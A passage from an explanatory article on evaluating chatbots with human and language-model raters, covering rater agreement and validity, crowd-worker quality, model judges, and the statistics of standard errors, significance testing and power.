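The last column of the table estimates how many raters are needed for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.75, using the Spearman–Brown formula. The researchers treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability.

| Quality | One rater | Average of about five | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
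| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Response quality | 0.22 | 0.59 | 11 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |

Müller and colleagues concluded that researchers should not rely on a single rater for any of these qualities, and that outsiders judge practical qualities such as usefulness more reliably than social ones such as rapport. By their own formula, adding raters can make up for a quality that raters barely perceive, although they wrote that it cannot. Doing so would take 22 raters per conversation, which would be too expensive for most studies.

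The workers rated whole conversations between people, all about movies, so the exact values may not apply to single chatbot responses scored 0, 1 or 2. But a kappa of 0.3 between individual raters is no reason to dismiss the average of five raters' scores, and when each response has only one rater, the scores may be noisy even if that rater is conscientious.

The researchers also calculated a simpler intraclass correlation that ignores who gave which rating, and it was 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities. They attributed this to some workers being stricter than others. But the 0.30 for satisfaction already counts differences in strictness as noise, so the two calculations should give similar results when workers get conversations at random. Both did give 0.22 for transparency, the 18th quality. Krippendorff's alpha, which also ignores who gave which rating, was 0.28 for satisfaction. The zeros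 may come from the way the software fitted the simpler model, so they are weak evidence that differences in strictness outweighed everything else.

Strictness matters less when every rater scores every system, as in the 2015 study, because a harsh rater then lowers all the systems' averages but mostly doesn't change their order. If different groups of raters score different systems, a difference in strictness can look like a difference in quality.

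Amidei and colleagues make a related argument for reporting a correlation between raters alongside their agreement. They reanalyzed 5,822 image descriptions that three experts had scored from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, too low to accept under Krippendorff's thresholds. But a rank correlation called *gamma* was 0.98, because the experts put the descriptions in nearly the same order. When they disagreed, the second expert consistently scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second.

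Gamma overstates agreement, though, because it leaves out every pair of items to which either rater gave equal scores. A three-level scale produces many such ties. In the paper's pilot study, three native English speakers rated the fluency of ten questions and reached a perfect gamma, but their kappa was below 0.4. They had only two possible answers, which made a perfect gamma easy to reach. Researchers who report gamma on a 0, 1, 2 scale should also report how many pairs it leaves out.

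### Raising agreement without better measurement

Researchers can improve agreement by making the task clearer. In the pilot surveys by Lowe and colleagues, for example, raters agreed more about informativeness after the researchers changed the question and its examples. Researchers can also raise measured agreement without improving the ratings.

The simplest way to raise agreement is to merge rating levels. *IGA* (2021), a paper about a writing assistant, had crowd workers rate text from 1 to 5, then combined 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, explicitly to increase agreement. Raters who had chosen 4 and 5 now counted as agreeing, though their opinions had not changed. The merged scores also no longer showed which texts a rater had found excellent and which only good.

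Another way is to remove raters who disagree with the others. In their study of debates and community meetings, Chen and colleagues started with two raters per session. If the pair's average weighted kappa was below 0.25, they recruited a third rater and dropped the outlier. They dropped the 10 raters mentioned earlier this way and ended with alphas between 0.51 and 0.67.

Selecting the raters who agree raises measured agreement even when everyone is guessing. If three people pick 0, 1 or 2 at random, any given pair matches a third of the time, but at least two of the three match 78% of the time, so keeping the best-matching pair for each item would give 78% agreement by chance. The effect is much weaker when researchers compare raters over many items, as Chen and colleagues did, but it doesn't disappear.

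A third way is to have raters redo work with low agreement. Wu and colleagues, whose chatbots bring up topics from earlier chats, used a 0, 1, 2 scale and divided the ratings into daily batches. If agreement on a batch was below 0.6, they told the raters to do it again. Two raters scored each sample, and a third decided when they disagreed. The final kappa was 0.70 overall and ranged from 0.63 for engagement to 0.76 for whether the chatbot had successfully changed the topic.

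Repeating batches with low agreement can also raise the reported agreement through luck alone. Suppose two raters' agreement on a batch is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, however carefully they work, so that their true average is 0.6. If researchers have every batch that scores 0.5 rated again until it scores 0.7, they will report 0.7. The raters may also learn to choose the label they expect the other person to choose. The 0.70 in the study by Wu and colleagues describes ratings that had already passed a test for agreement, so it isn't comparable with the 0.31 for NRM-hyb, although none of this shows that the 0.70 was inflated.

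Such checks are still useful because some crowd workers click through a task without reading, and others misunderstand the rubric. Their labels add noise and can hide a real difference between systems. Low agreement on a batch is often the first sign of such a problem, so it is worth investigating. Wu and colleagues also trained their raters and made them pass a test on ten conversations before they started, which should have prevented some misunderstandings.

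Checks for careless raters are safest when they don't depend on how raters score the contested items. Müller and colleagues removed workers who failed an explicit instruction to tick a particular box, rated a nonsensical conversation as if it were a normal one, or finished impossibly fast. A careful rater with unusual taste passes all three tests but might fail a test based on agreement with others, and the study would then lose an honest opinion. Researchers who do exclude raters or repeat batches can publish the agreement from before and after, so readers can see how much the selection changed it.

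### Consistent raters can still be wrong

Agreement shows that raters apply a rubric in the same way. *Validity* is whether the scores measure what the researchers want to measure. A set of scores can have either one without the other.

A rubric that gave 2 points to every response of more than ten words would produce almost perfect agreement, but it would measure length. Raters may also all give full marks to a response with the wrong height for Mount Fuji if none of them notices the mistake. Averaging more raters' scores doesn't remove an error they all make, and the Spearman–Brown formula counts it as reliability.

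A shared general impression can have the same effect. In the movie study, ratings of satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system were so closely correlated that Müller and colleagues suspected a *halo effect*, in which people form one overall opinion and repeat it for every question. The raters' moderate agreement about "accuracy" may therefore partly reflect agreement about whether they liked the conversation.

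Cao and Huang found that the more consistent of two rating methods was much less accurate, though their rater was a language model. The model judged, on a five-level scale, how much simulated users knew about a subject. The researchers had assigned each user's level in advance, so they could check the judgments. When the model judged from the user's question alone, repeated runs agreed with a kappa of 0.58, but only 20% of its judgments were correct, no better than guessing. When it first asked the user about the subject, kappa was slightly lower, at 0.51, but 77% of its judgments were correct.

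Average ratings can be accurate even when raters disagree. If raters make random errors that don't favor any system, their labels will often differ, but the average over enough responses will still be close to what careful raters would have given. Disagreement can also reflect real differences among users, since a joke that only half of them would enjoy should split a representative sample of raters. Amidei and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about generated language to differences in background knowledge, education and ideas about good language, which no rubric can remove.

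*Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018) warns that researchers who concentrate on reducing disagreement may end up rewarding less human-like language. On the 0, 1, 2 scale, raters can easily agree on a score for a bland, correct reply but are divided over irony and humor. A rubric repeatedly revised to raise kappa could therefore drift toward rewarding qualities that are easy to recognize.

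Researchers can tell differences of opinion from carelessness by giving raters some of the same responses again a few weeks later. A rater who repeats most of their earlier labels but disagrees with everyone else probably has a stable view. A rater who contradicts their own labels may be guessing or may find the rubric unclear.

Researchers can test the validity of ratings only by comparing them with something else. Wu and colleagues built a version of their method into a live role-playing chatbot and randomly assigned users to the old or new version. In a two-week test with more than 100,000 users, conversations averaged 27.9 turns with the new version and 22.8 with the old one. (One sentence in the paper gives 31.3 for the new version, which contradicts the paper's own table.) Longer conversations do not necessarily mean better responses, and the live system differed from the ones the raters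 had scored. The result still supports the raters' preference for the new method, whereas their kappa of 0.70 measures only how far they agreed with one another.

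## Who should do the rating?

Raters can only score what they know enough to judge. Chatbot research commonly uses four kinds of rater, who differ in what they know.

| Rater | Can usually judge | Often can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Whether the response reads naturally and fits the visible text | Whether a specialist claim is true, or what the writer of the message wanted |
| Trained or expert rater | The same, plus how the rubric treats awkward cases and whether claims in their own field are true | What the writer wanted |
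| Person who had the conversation | What they wanted, what they already knew and whether they enjoyed it | Whether an unfamiliar claim is true |
| Language model | Whether the response fits the text and whether many factual claims are true | How a person would feel on receiving it |

### Crowd workers and teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, gave crowd workers and English teachers the same rating task. They took 200 Reddit story prompts, each with a human-written story, and had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write stories for the same prompts. No story was longer than 150 words. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The researchers expected the human stories to score higher on all four. GPT-2's sentences were generally grammatical,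 but its stories often drifted from the prompt.

One group of workers saw only GPT-2's stories. Three other groups, each on a different day, saw only the human-written stories. A fifth group saw both stories for each prompt side by side. The table shows how much higher the human-written stories scored than GPT-2's.

| Quality | Workers who saw one kind of story | Workers who saw both | Teachers |
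|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |

Workers who saw only one kind of story gave GPT-2's stories almost the same scores as human-written ones. The researchers think that raters adjust to what they see, so someone who reads one incoherent story after another becomes more generous. The scale may have made this worse, because it labeled only the ends, "lowest" and "highest". The teachers suggested a standard rubric.

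The teachers did much better, but expertise may not be the only reason. The same three teachers rated both sets, the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, so they could compare the two kinds. The workers who saw both kinds could compare them too, and the gaps between their scores for human and GPT-2 stories were about 60% as large as the teachers' for relevance and two thirds as large for coherence and likability. Researchers can therefore fix much of the problem without hiring experts, by having every rater score every system.

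Three certified teachers from the freelancing site Upwork later repeated the task and also rated the human stories clearly higher. Neither result depended on close agreement among the raters. The original teachers' Krippendorff's alpha for coherence was only 0.14 on the human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's, but their averages still separated the two.

Two of the teachers also met to discuss 60 of the ratings they had disagreed on most. Before the discussion they rated the stories again, and one of them contradicted their own earlier score in about 20% of cases. After the discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining differences came from how strict each teacher was. Crowd workers who never meet can't settle disagreements this way.

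The teachers cost more than the crowd workers, but the difference may largely disappear once rushed ratings are excluded. Rating 200 stories three times cost $144 with crowd workers, $187.50 with the first teachers and $262.50 with teachers hired on Upwork. About 42% of the crowd ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. If those ratings are worthless, each remaining crowd rating cost about 41 cents, compared with 31 cents for the first teachers and 44 cents for those on Upwork. Chat replies are shorter than these stories, so a smaller share of workers may skip reading them.

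### Does the choice of rater change which system wins?

Web search researchers have compared raters on a larger scale. Their raters judge how relevant a page is to a query, often on three levels. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared "gold" raters, who wrote the query, with "silver" raters, who were experts in the task, and "bronze" raters, who were neither. The three groups agreed poorly about individual pages. The search systems' scores and rankings also changed with the group, but the differences were small and consistent.

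*Overview of EIREX 2011* (2012) describes an evaluation in which students scored web pages 0, 1 or 2. In the previous year's evaluation, two students had judged every page, and they agreed about as well as the assessors at TREC, a long-running American series of search evaluations. Their disagreements had no significant effect on the results.

The quality of a crowd can vary a lot. *Mix and Match* (2018) compared two sets of crowd judgments with those of assessors at NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC. After the researchers reduced the labels to relevant or not relevant, one crowd matched the assessors about 80% of the time, and the other was 10 to 15% less accurate. With the weaker crowd, majority voting did much worse than a method that estimates each worker's reliability and gives more reliable workers more weight.

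In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023), Sakai, Tao and colleagues served as the gold raters, writing the queries and judging 10,333 pairs of queries and pages. Two hired raters also judged each pair, and the hired raters were more generous. The researchers then rechecked pages that they had rejected but the hired raters had accepted, and decided that almost half were relevant. They concluded that a rater's motivation and training may matter more than whether the rater wrote the query.

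These results are encouraging for chatbot researchers who can't afford experts. But unlike most queries, a casual remark may not state what its author wants. Someone who writes "my skin is so dry" could want advice or sympathy.

### The people who had the conversation

The writer of a message seems the obvious person to score the reply, and the 2015 Weibo study approximated this by telling raters to imagine that they had written the post. Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023) tested how well outsiders can stand in for participants in *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*. They analyzed 13,226 exchanges between 155 people and a dialogue system that a hidden human operator controlled. Five outsiders rated, from 1 to 7, how much the person was enjoying each exchange.

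In two rounds of recordings, each with 30 people, participants also watched the video afterwards and rated their own enjoyment. The correlation between a participant's ratings and the average of the five onlookers' ratings was 0.45 in one round and 0.41 in the other. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.79 across participants, so onlookers could follow some people's feelings quite well and others' hardly at all.

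Participants and onlookers also answered 18 questions about the conversation as a whole. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.38 on whether it was unsatisfying and 0.35 on whether it was engrossing, but at only 0.07 on whether it was cooperative. A single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in the onlookers' answers, which suggests that they mostly reported one general impression.

Enjoyment is harder for onlookers to judge than relevance, so these figures probably understate how well they can apply a 0, 1, 2 rubric. The figures are still a good reason not to ask onlookers whether a user was satisfied. Participants may also be better judges of relevance. Sakai and colleagues describe an experiment at Google in which people who had made a search were more reliable than others at choosing the better page of results.

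Participants are useful as raters only if they have a real stake in the conversation. Cao and Huang had ten graduate students in computer science and artificial intelligence play users at five levels of expertise, then rate the chatbot's answers. A student playing a novice has to guess whether a novice would understand the answer, just as an onlooker would.

### Which details of the task change the scores?

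Karpinska and colleagues ran a task on three days with the same 200 human stories and the same requirements, but different workers. The average relevance rating was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. The stories hadn't changed, so the difference came from the workers. A researcher who had an old system rated last month and a new one rated today could mistake a gap like this for an improvement.

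Workers from countries where English is not the main language rated the same stories lower than workers from English-speaking countries did. They gave the stories 3.25 for relevance and 3.45 for coherence, while workers from English-speaking countries gave them 3.46 to 3.71 for relevance and 3.92 to 4.11 for coherence. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers that evaluated English text, and only 11 mentioned restricting workers by country or testing their English.

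Mechanical Turk lets researchers restrict a task to workers with a good record, but requiring an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 approved tasks only lowered the average relevance rating from 3.66 to 3.60. Clients rarely reject work, so an estimated 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more.

Working time was more revealing, although the platform's figures were misleading because workers open several tasks at once. The platform recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the gaps between their submissions averaged 22 seconds. When the researchers removed everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds from the second day's results, average coherence rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38.

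Karpinska and colleagues didn't vary the pay, so their study can't show its effect, but the flat rate per story rewarded rushing. At 20 cents a story, the worker who took 22 seconds earned about $33 an hour. Someone who read as carefully as the teachers, who took about 70 seconds, would have earned about $10 an hour. Paying for expected reading time and limiting the number of items per worker would reduce this incentive.

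**Training and instructions.** The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories before their scores settled, while most crowd workers rated only one or two. Practice items that don't count toward the results would help. Sakai and colleagues review two studies in which better instructions made ordinary raters more accurate. In one, experts wrote a short statement of what the searcher wanted. In the other, crowd workers had to copy out the passage that justified their judgment. Someone rating a chatbot could similarly quote the words that add something new before giving a response a 2.

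Raters judge an item partly by comparison with what came before it. Sakai and colleagues cite an experiment with the Bing search engine in which a page's label depended on how relevant the previous page was. In another experiment, the quality of the first 20 documents affected the scores of the next 28. Shuffling the responses separately for each rater, as the 2015 study did, stops these effects from consistently favoring one system, though it doesn't remove them.

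Nobody told the teachers that a computer had written the second set of stories. They spent longer on those stories, an average of 87 seconds instead of 70, partly because they were trying to work out what the author had meant. Without this blinding, a rater might have given up sooner and marked the story down, or excused its faults.

Removing unreliable ratings can also change the results. *On the Reliability of Relevance Assessments with Students* (2012) used judgments from more than 180 students, whose average kappa was 0.37. Dropping the judgments with the lowest agreement changed the search services' scores by a root mean square difference of between 0.02 and 0.12. Researchers should therefore choose their exclusion rules before they see which system the rules help.

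### When a crowd worker asks a chatbot

A crowd worker can paste the context, the response and the rubric into a chatbot and copy its answer, so researchers who pay for human ratings may unknowingly collect a chatbot's instead. Chatbot use can sometimes be recognized from the style of a written answer, but not from a score of 0, 1 or 2.

The usual checks offer little protection against workers who have a chatbot do the rating. A chatbot can follow an instruction to tick a particular box and can recognize a nonsensical conversation. Copying the text back and forth takes time, so the worker may also pass a check for answering too quickly.

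High agreement can even be a symptom. Suppose two people give a response the same label 55% of the time, a person and a chatbot also match 55% of the time, and two workers who use the same chatbot match 95% of the time. If 40% of workers use it, both members of a pair will do so 16% of the time, and overall agreement will be

0.16 × 0.95 + 0.84 × 0.55 = 0.61.

Agreement has risen from 55% to 61%, but the study now has fewer independent opinions than it has raters.

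Workers paid to rate responses may have a chatbot do it for them, which costs researchers more than asking the chatbot themselves. Researchers can make this less likely by working with a small group of raters they know, or by having people rate in a supervised room. They can also have popular chatbots score the same responses and look for workers whose labels match a chatbot's far more closely than other workers' do. A close match isn't proof, because a careful rater and a good model will often agree.

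### Language models as raters

Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2026), in *Talking Surveys*, used a language model with a 0, 1, 2 rubric. Their chatbot interviewed 80 people in Britain, some by text and some through a talking avatar, and they wanted to know which version drew better answers. The model was therefore scoring what people had said to a chatbot. They had GPT-4.1 label 2,265 answers for three qualities:

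- **Relevance:** 0 for irrelevant, 1 for partially relevant, 2 for highly relevant.
- **Specificity:** 0 for general descriptions, 1 for specific concepts, 2 for specific concepts with detailed examples.
- **Clarity:** 0 for illegible, 1 for incomplete or partly legible, 2 for clear and well expressed.

The researchers revised the prompt several times after reading the labels. For example, they added that typing errors should not lower the clarity score of an otherwise clear answer. They also shuffled the answers into random batches so the model wouldn't always judge an answer against the same others. They ran the final prompt three times, took a majority vote, then reviewed the labels and corrected 3.6% of them.

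The model's labels correlated with the reviewed labels at 0.99 for relevance, 0.97 for specificity and 0.95 for clarity. These figures are weak evidence of how well the model matches people, because the reviewed labels were the model's labels with a few changes. A reviewer who sees a plausible 1 will probably leave it, even if they would have chosen 2 themselves. An independent test would have people label a sample without seeing the model's labels.

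Cao and Huang did compare a model's ratings with separate human ones, on scales of 1 to 5. They reported an average AC2, the agreement measure described earlier, of 0.79 between the model and people (the values in their table average 0.78) and 0.72 between people. But people agreed better with each other than with the model in 5 of the table's 12 cases, which cover three qualities in four settings. The largest gap in the model's favor, 0.85 to 0.52, was in the case where people agreed least with each other.

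The two averages also measure different things, because the human average compares individual people with each other, while the model's compares the model with the combined score of several people.

### Why an average is easier to match

Averaging cancels out some of each person's moods, tastes and slips, so any rater will match the average of several people better than they match one person. If two people's scores correlate at r, a new rater's correlation with the average of k people is higher than their correlation with one person by a factor of

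√(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)).

In the study of movie recommendations, r was 0.30 for satisfaction, so with five people the factor is about 1.5. If a sixth person who is no better than the others joins, that person's scores correlate at 0.30 with each of the five but at 0.45 with the average of the five. Someone comparing those two numbers would wrongly conclude that the sixth person was a better rater. Even a perfect rater, who always gave the average score of a huge panel, would correlate at only 0.55 with one person, compared with 0.83 with the average of five.

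AC2 is calculated differently from a correlation, but the same advantage applies. A fair test gives the model and a person the same target:

1. Several people and the model score the same sample of responses.
2. The researchers set one person aside and average the others' scores.
3. They measure how close the model comes to that average, and how close the person comes.
4. They repeat this for each person, then test whether the model does at least as well as people do, allowing for chance.

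A model that passes can replace one typical rater on that task. But if all the human raters miss an error, a model that catches it will score lower.

### Can models replace people?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a strong case for using models as raters in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, a study of how well 49 chatbots give emotional support. They argue that human ratings are too inconsistent to serve as the standard. They report that agreement between people levels off at a correlation of about 0.45, while a panel of five models reached about 0.84. Collecting some 17,800 judged conversations cost about $541, or 3 cents each, while a single crowd rating of a short story cost 24 cents.

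The 0.84 is less impressive than it looks because it describes a panel of five models, which individually correlated at between 0.47 and 0.63. If 0.45 is the correlation between two individual people, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.80 for the average of five people, nearly as high as the panel.

Models can agree with one another and still disagree with people. On a set of real support conversations, the model ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40, and a stricter measure that corrects for tied scores gave 0.15. The researchers partly blame the human ratings, which were bunched near the top of the scale, and acknowledge that their checks don't replace a trial in which people use the same rubric.

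Their results do show how to use models better. On a 10-point scale, the typical difference between two runs of the same model was 0.095, but between different models it was 1.439, about 15 times as large. Running GPT-4.1 three times, as Krajcovic and colleagues did, therefore removes random variation but leaves most of the model's bias. Three models from different companies would be a better panel. When Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric so that models could count features of a response, disagreement among the strong models fell by 85%, but a weak model barely improved. Agreement is easier on countable features, even if they aren't the ones that matter.

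Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRRORBENCH*, had models judge how human-like simulated users sounded. The scores changed with the choice of judge, and so did some rankings where the scores were close. A mean of 1.6 from one model is therefore not comparable with the same mean from another, and a study that switches to a newer judge has to rescore its old systems.

A model used as a judge may prefer long responses. Researchers can test for this by adding a sentence that adds no information to some responses and checking whether their informativeness scores rise. Using human raters instead doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since Huang and colleagues point out that human ratings also favor length and fluency, and a model that learns to match those ratings will pick up the same preference.

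A judge may also favor responses from itself or a closely related model. Suppose a judge from company P gives P's chatbot 1.7 and Q's chatbot 1.5, and a judge from company Q gives the reverse. At least one judge is favoring its own company's chatbot, but the scores alone don't show which. Human raters who don't know which chatbot wrote each response can resolve the disagreement, as can a judge from a third company if it wasn't trained on either chatbot's output.

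Models are good at rating the parts of a rubric that depend on the text, such as whether a response repeats the context or contradicts itself. They can also check many facts that a crowd worker would miss. They are a poor substitute for human raters when the question is whether people enjoy a reply, find it funny or want to continue the conversation, because those judgments can only be checked against what people say or do.

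Researchers can combine human and model ratings by having a model score every response and people score a random sample from each system. They then correct each system's model average by the gap between the human and model averages on its sample. Suppose the model gives system A a mean of 1.62 and system B a mean of 1.58. On the samples, people score A's responses 0.12 lower on average than the model does, but B's only 0.02 lower. The corrected means are 1.50 for A and 1.56 for B, which puts B ahead. Applying the same correction to both systems would have left A ahead.

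## When does a higher average mean a better system?

System B's lead of 0.06 points in the last example could easily disappear if the researchers ran the study again. They would choose other contexts, some easier to answer than the first set, and probably other raters with different tastes. The systems might also respond differently, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a study usually scores only one response to each context.

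Training also involves some chance. The neural networks in the 2015 Weibo study used a search procedure that always produces the same reply to the same post, but their training started from random settings. Shang and colleagues suspected that these random starts partly explain why the three networks wrote such different replies. Training the same network again might therefore have led to a different average.

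### How precise is an average?

The *standard error* of an average is the typical distance between that average and the one that an unlimited number of contexts and raters would give. Suppose a system gives one response to each of n contexts, and k raters score every response. As before, the variance of the labels splits into differences between responses (the *between-item variance*) and raters' disagreement about the same response (the *residual variance*). Approximately,

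variance of the mean = (between-item variance + residual variance / k) / n,

and the standard error is the square root of that.

In the 2015 study, the published shares give NRM-hyb's labels a standard deviation of 0.78 and a variance of 0.61. They don't show how the variance divides, so the rest of this calculation assumes that 30% of it lies between items, which is roughly in line with the raters' modest agreement. That makes the between-item variance 0.18 and the residual variance 0.42. With 110 posts and five raters,

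(0.18 + 0.42 / 5) / 110 = 0.0024,

so the standard error is about 0.05. If the between-item share were anywhere from 10% to 60%, the standard error would be between 0.04 and 0.06.

NRM-loc's standard error is also about 0.05. If the two systems had answered separate sets of posts, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. NRM-hyb led by 0.09, so a 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side, would run from −0.05 to 0.23. The data are therefore compatible with either a substantial lead for NRM-hyb or a slight lead for NRM-loc.

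More raters would help only a little, because k divides just the residual variance. The table applies the same assumptions to other designs.

| Contexts | Raters per response | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10 | 550 | 0.064 |
| 110 | 5 | 550 | 0.049 |
| 275 | 2 | 550 | 0.038 |
| 550 | 1 | 550 | 0.033 |
| 110 | 20 | 2,200 | 0.043 |
| 440 | 5 | 2,200 | 0.025 |

With 110 posts, even an unlimited number of raters could not bring the standard error below 0.041, because knowing exactly how good those 110 responses are would still leave uncertainty about how the system would do on other posts.

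Adding posts can't fully replace adding raters either. The formula assumes that a rater's disagreements with the others are unrelated from one response to the next. But if the same five people score everything and some prefer NRM-hyb's style, that preference affects every post. Suppose raters' preferences between the two systems have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. With five raters, these preferences add a standard error of 0.1 / √5 ≈ 0.045 to the difference between the systems' averages, however many posts the study uses. Using one rater per response is therefore a good choice only if many people share the work.

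### Using the same contexts for every system

Shang and colleagues gave all five systems the same posts, which makes comparisons between any two of them more precise. A difficult post tends to lower both systems' scores, so its effect partly cancels when researchers subtract one score from the other. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these per-post differences divided by √n, where n is the number of posts.

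The gain depends on how strongly the two systems' scores correlate across posts. If NRM-hyb's and NRM-loc's average scores for each post correlate at 0.3, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.071 to 0.059, and at 0.5 it falls to 0.050. The correlation would have to be above about 0.57 for a lead of 0.09 to be *statistically significant* at the usual level. That means the *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large between equally good systems, is below 5%.

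Pairing can't cancel the luck of which response a system happened to produce.

### How many independent comparisons did the 2015 study have?

Shang and colleagues concluded that NRM-hyb was significantly better than every other system, with a p-value of 3.09% for its lead over NRM-loc. The rough calculation above gives about 20% without pairing. The published ranks may explain the difference.

Their Friedman test ranks the systems within each "block" and checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If each post is a block, the study has 110 of them. If each rater's judgment of each post is a separate block, it has 550. With a rank of 1 for a win, 2 for a loss and 1.5 for a tie, a system's average rank is

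1.5 − (wins − losses) / (2 × number of blocks).

NRM-hyb's average rank against NRM-loc was 1.465. With 110 blocks, that would mean 7.7 more wins than losses, which is impossible even allowing for rounding the rank to three decimals. None of the eight published pairs of ranks is possible with 110 blocks, but all are possible with 550.

The p-values are also consistent with 550 blocks. With that many, a p-value of 3.09% implies that raters gave the two systems equal scores in about 42% of the comparisons, which is plausible on a three-level scale. With 110 blocks, about 88% would have to be ties. According to the paper, the average ranks cover all annotations, but it doesn't specify what the test counted as a block, so the figure of 550 is inferred from its table.

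If the inference is right, the test treated five raters' opinions of the same two responses as five independent comparisons. They aren't independent, because most raters will probably prefer NRM-hyb's reply to a post if it is unusually good. A standard correction divides the test statistic by 1 + 4 × r, where r is the correlation between two raters' preferences on the same post. The table applies this correction to the five closest comparisons the researchers tested, leaving out the one between the retrieval system and NRM-glo, which was never close to significant.

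| Comparison | Published p-value | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRM-hyb and NRM-glo | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| NRM-hyb and retrieval | 0.32% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| NRM-loc and NRM-glo | 2.01% | 5.0% | 12% |
| NRM-hyb and NRM-loc | 3.09% | 6.8% | 15% |
| NRM-loc and retrieval | 6.20% | 11% | 21% |

NRM-hyb's lead over NRM-loc stops being significant once r is above about 0.05. The true value of r is unknown, but raters who agreed at all about individual responses probably agreed somewhat about which of two responses was better. NRM-hyb's leads over NRM-glo and the retrieval system remain significant at higher values of r, and its lead over the translation program is so large that the value of r doesn't matter.

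Researchers can avoid the problem by counting each context once. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe a randomization test for machine translation that also suits ratings:

1. Choose a random subset of the contexts and swap the two systems' scores on them, keeping all the raters' labels for a response together.
2. Calculate the difference between the two averages again.
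3. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the real one.

### Testing many pairs

Shang and colleagues published tests of eight pairs of systems. If the systems in every pair were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Tests that share a system aren't independent, so the figure is only approximate.

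The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.625% here. Six of the eight published p-values are below 5%, but only four are below 0.625%. NRM-hyb's lead over NRM-loc and NRM-loc's lead over NRM-glo are no longer significant. The *Holm procedure*, which is less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 5%/8, the next with 5%/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It keeps the same four results.

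The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* keeps all six but gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences, while the other two limit the chance of any false alarm. The weaker guarantee may be enough for developers choosing several ideas to test further. A paper whose main claim is that one system beats another needs the stricter guarantee, unless the researchers named that comparison in advance as the only one that would count.

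The number of tests grows quickly when raters score several qualities. Five systems make ten pairs, and testing each pair on four qualities takes 40 tests. Corrections for multiple testing don't fix a test that counts the same response five times, because they start from p-values that are already too small.

### Significant is not the same as large

With enough contexts, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Under the assumptions above, if two systems were each rated on 21,000 separate contexts, a difference of 0.01 between their averages would be significant. That is one point per 100 responses, which few users would notice.

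A difference that isn't significant doesn't prove that two systems are equal. The confidence interval for the difference between NRM-hyb and NRM-loc, −0.05 to 0.23, includes zero, but it also includes a lead of 20 points per 100 responses. A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value alone because it shows how large the difference might be. Researchers can also decide before collecting ratings how large a lead would make switching to the new system worthwhile.

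### How many contexts does a study need?

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study gets a statistically significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In an example by Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer one chatbot to another. A study of 100 people has more than 80% power to detect this preference, while a study of 25 has about 30%.

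For average scores, a rough rule for 80% power is

contexts needed = 7.85 × variance of the difference on one context / (true difference)².

With five raters and the variances assumed for NRM-hyb and NRM-loc, the rule gives these numbers of contexts for each system.

| True difference | Separate contexts | Same contexts, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,740 | 870 |
| 0.10 | 430 | 220 |
| 0.20 | 110 | 54 |
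| 0.40 | 27 | 14 |

These figures are optimistic because the formula ignores raters' personal preferences for one system. Card and colleagues included such preferences when they estimated the power of typical studies by simulation. They used large existing datasets to set realistic amounts of variation between raters and between texts, then generated artificial ratings with a known difference between two systems. They counted how often a significance test detected that difference.

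They also examined 117 comparisons between a new system and its best rival, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. With the high variation found in most of their datasets, that design had too little statistical power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.4 on the 0, 1, 2 scale. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.1 on the 0, 1, 2 scale, slightly more than NRM-hyb's 0.09 lead over NRM-loc, required 10 or more raters for each of 100 items.

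Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. In a study with a standard error of 0.07, a lead is significant only if it is about 0.14 or more. If the true lead is 0.10, the study will detect it less than a third of the time and, when it does, will overstate it by about 40% or more. If the true lead is only 0.02, about one significant result in five will favor the worse system. Readers mostly see the significant results, because those are easier to publish.

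Before running a study, researchers have to choose the difference they will use to calculate its power. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference, because the same chance variation affects both that difference and the study's result.

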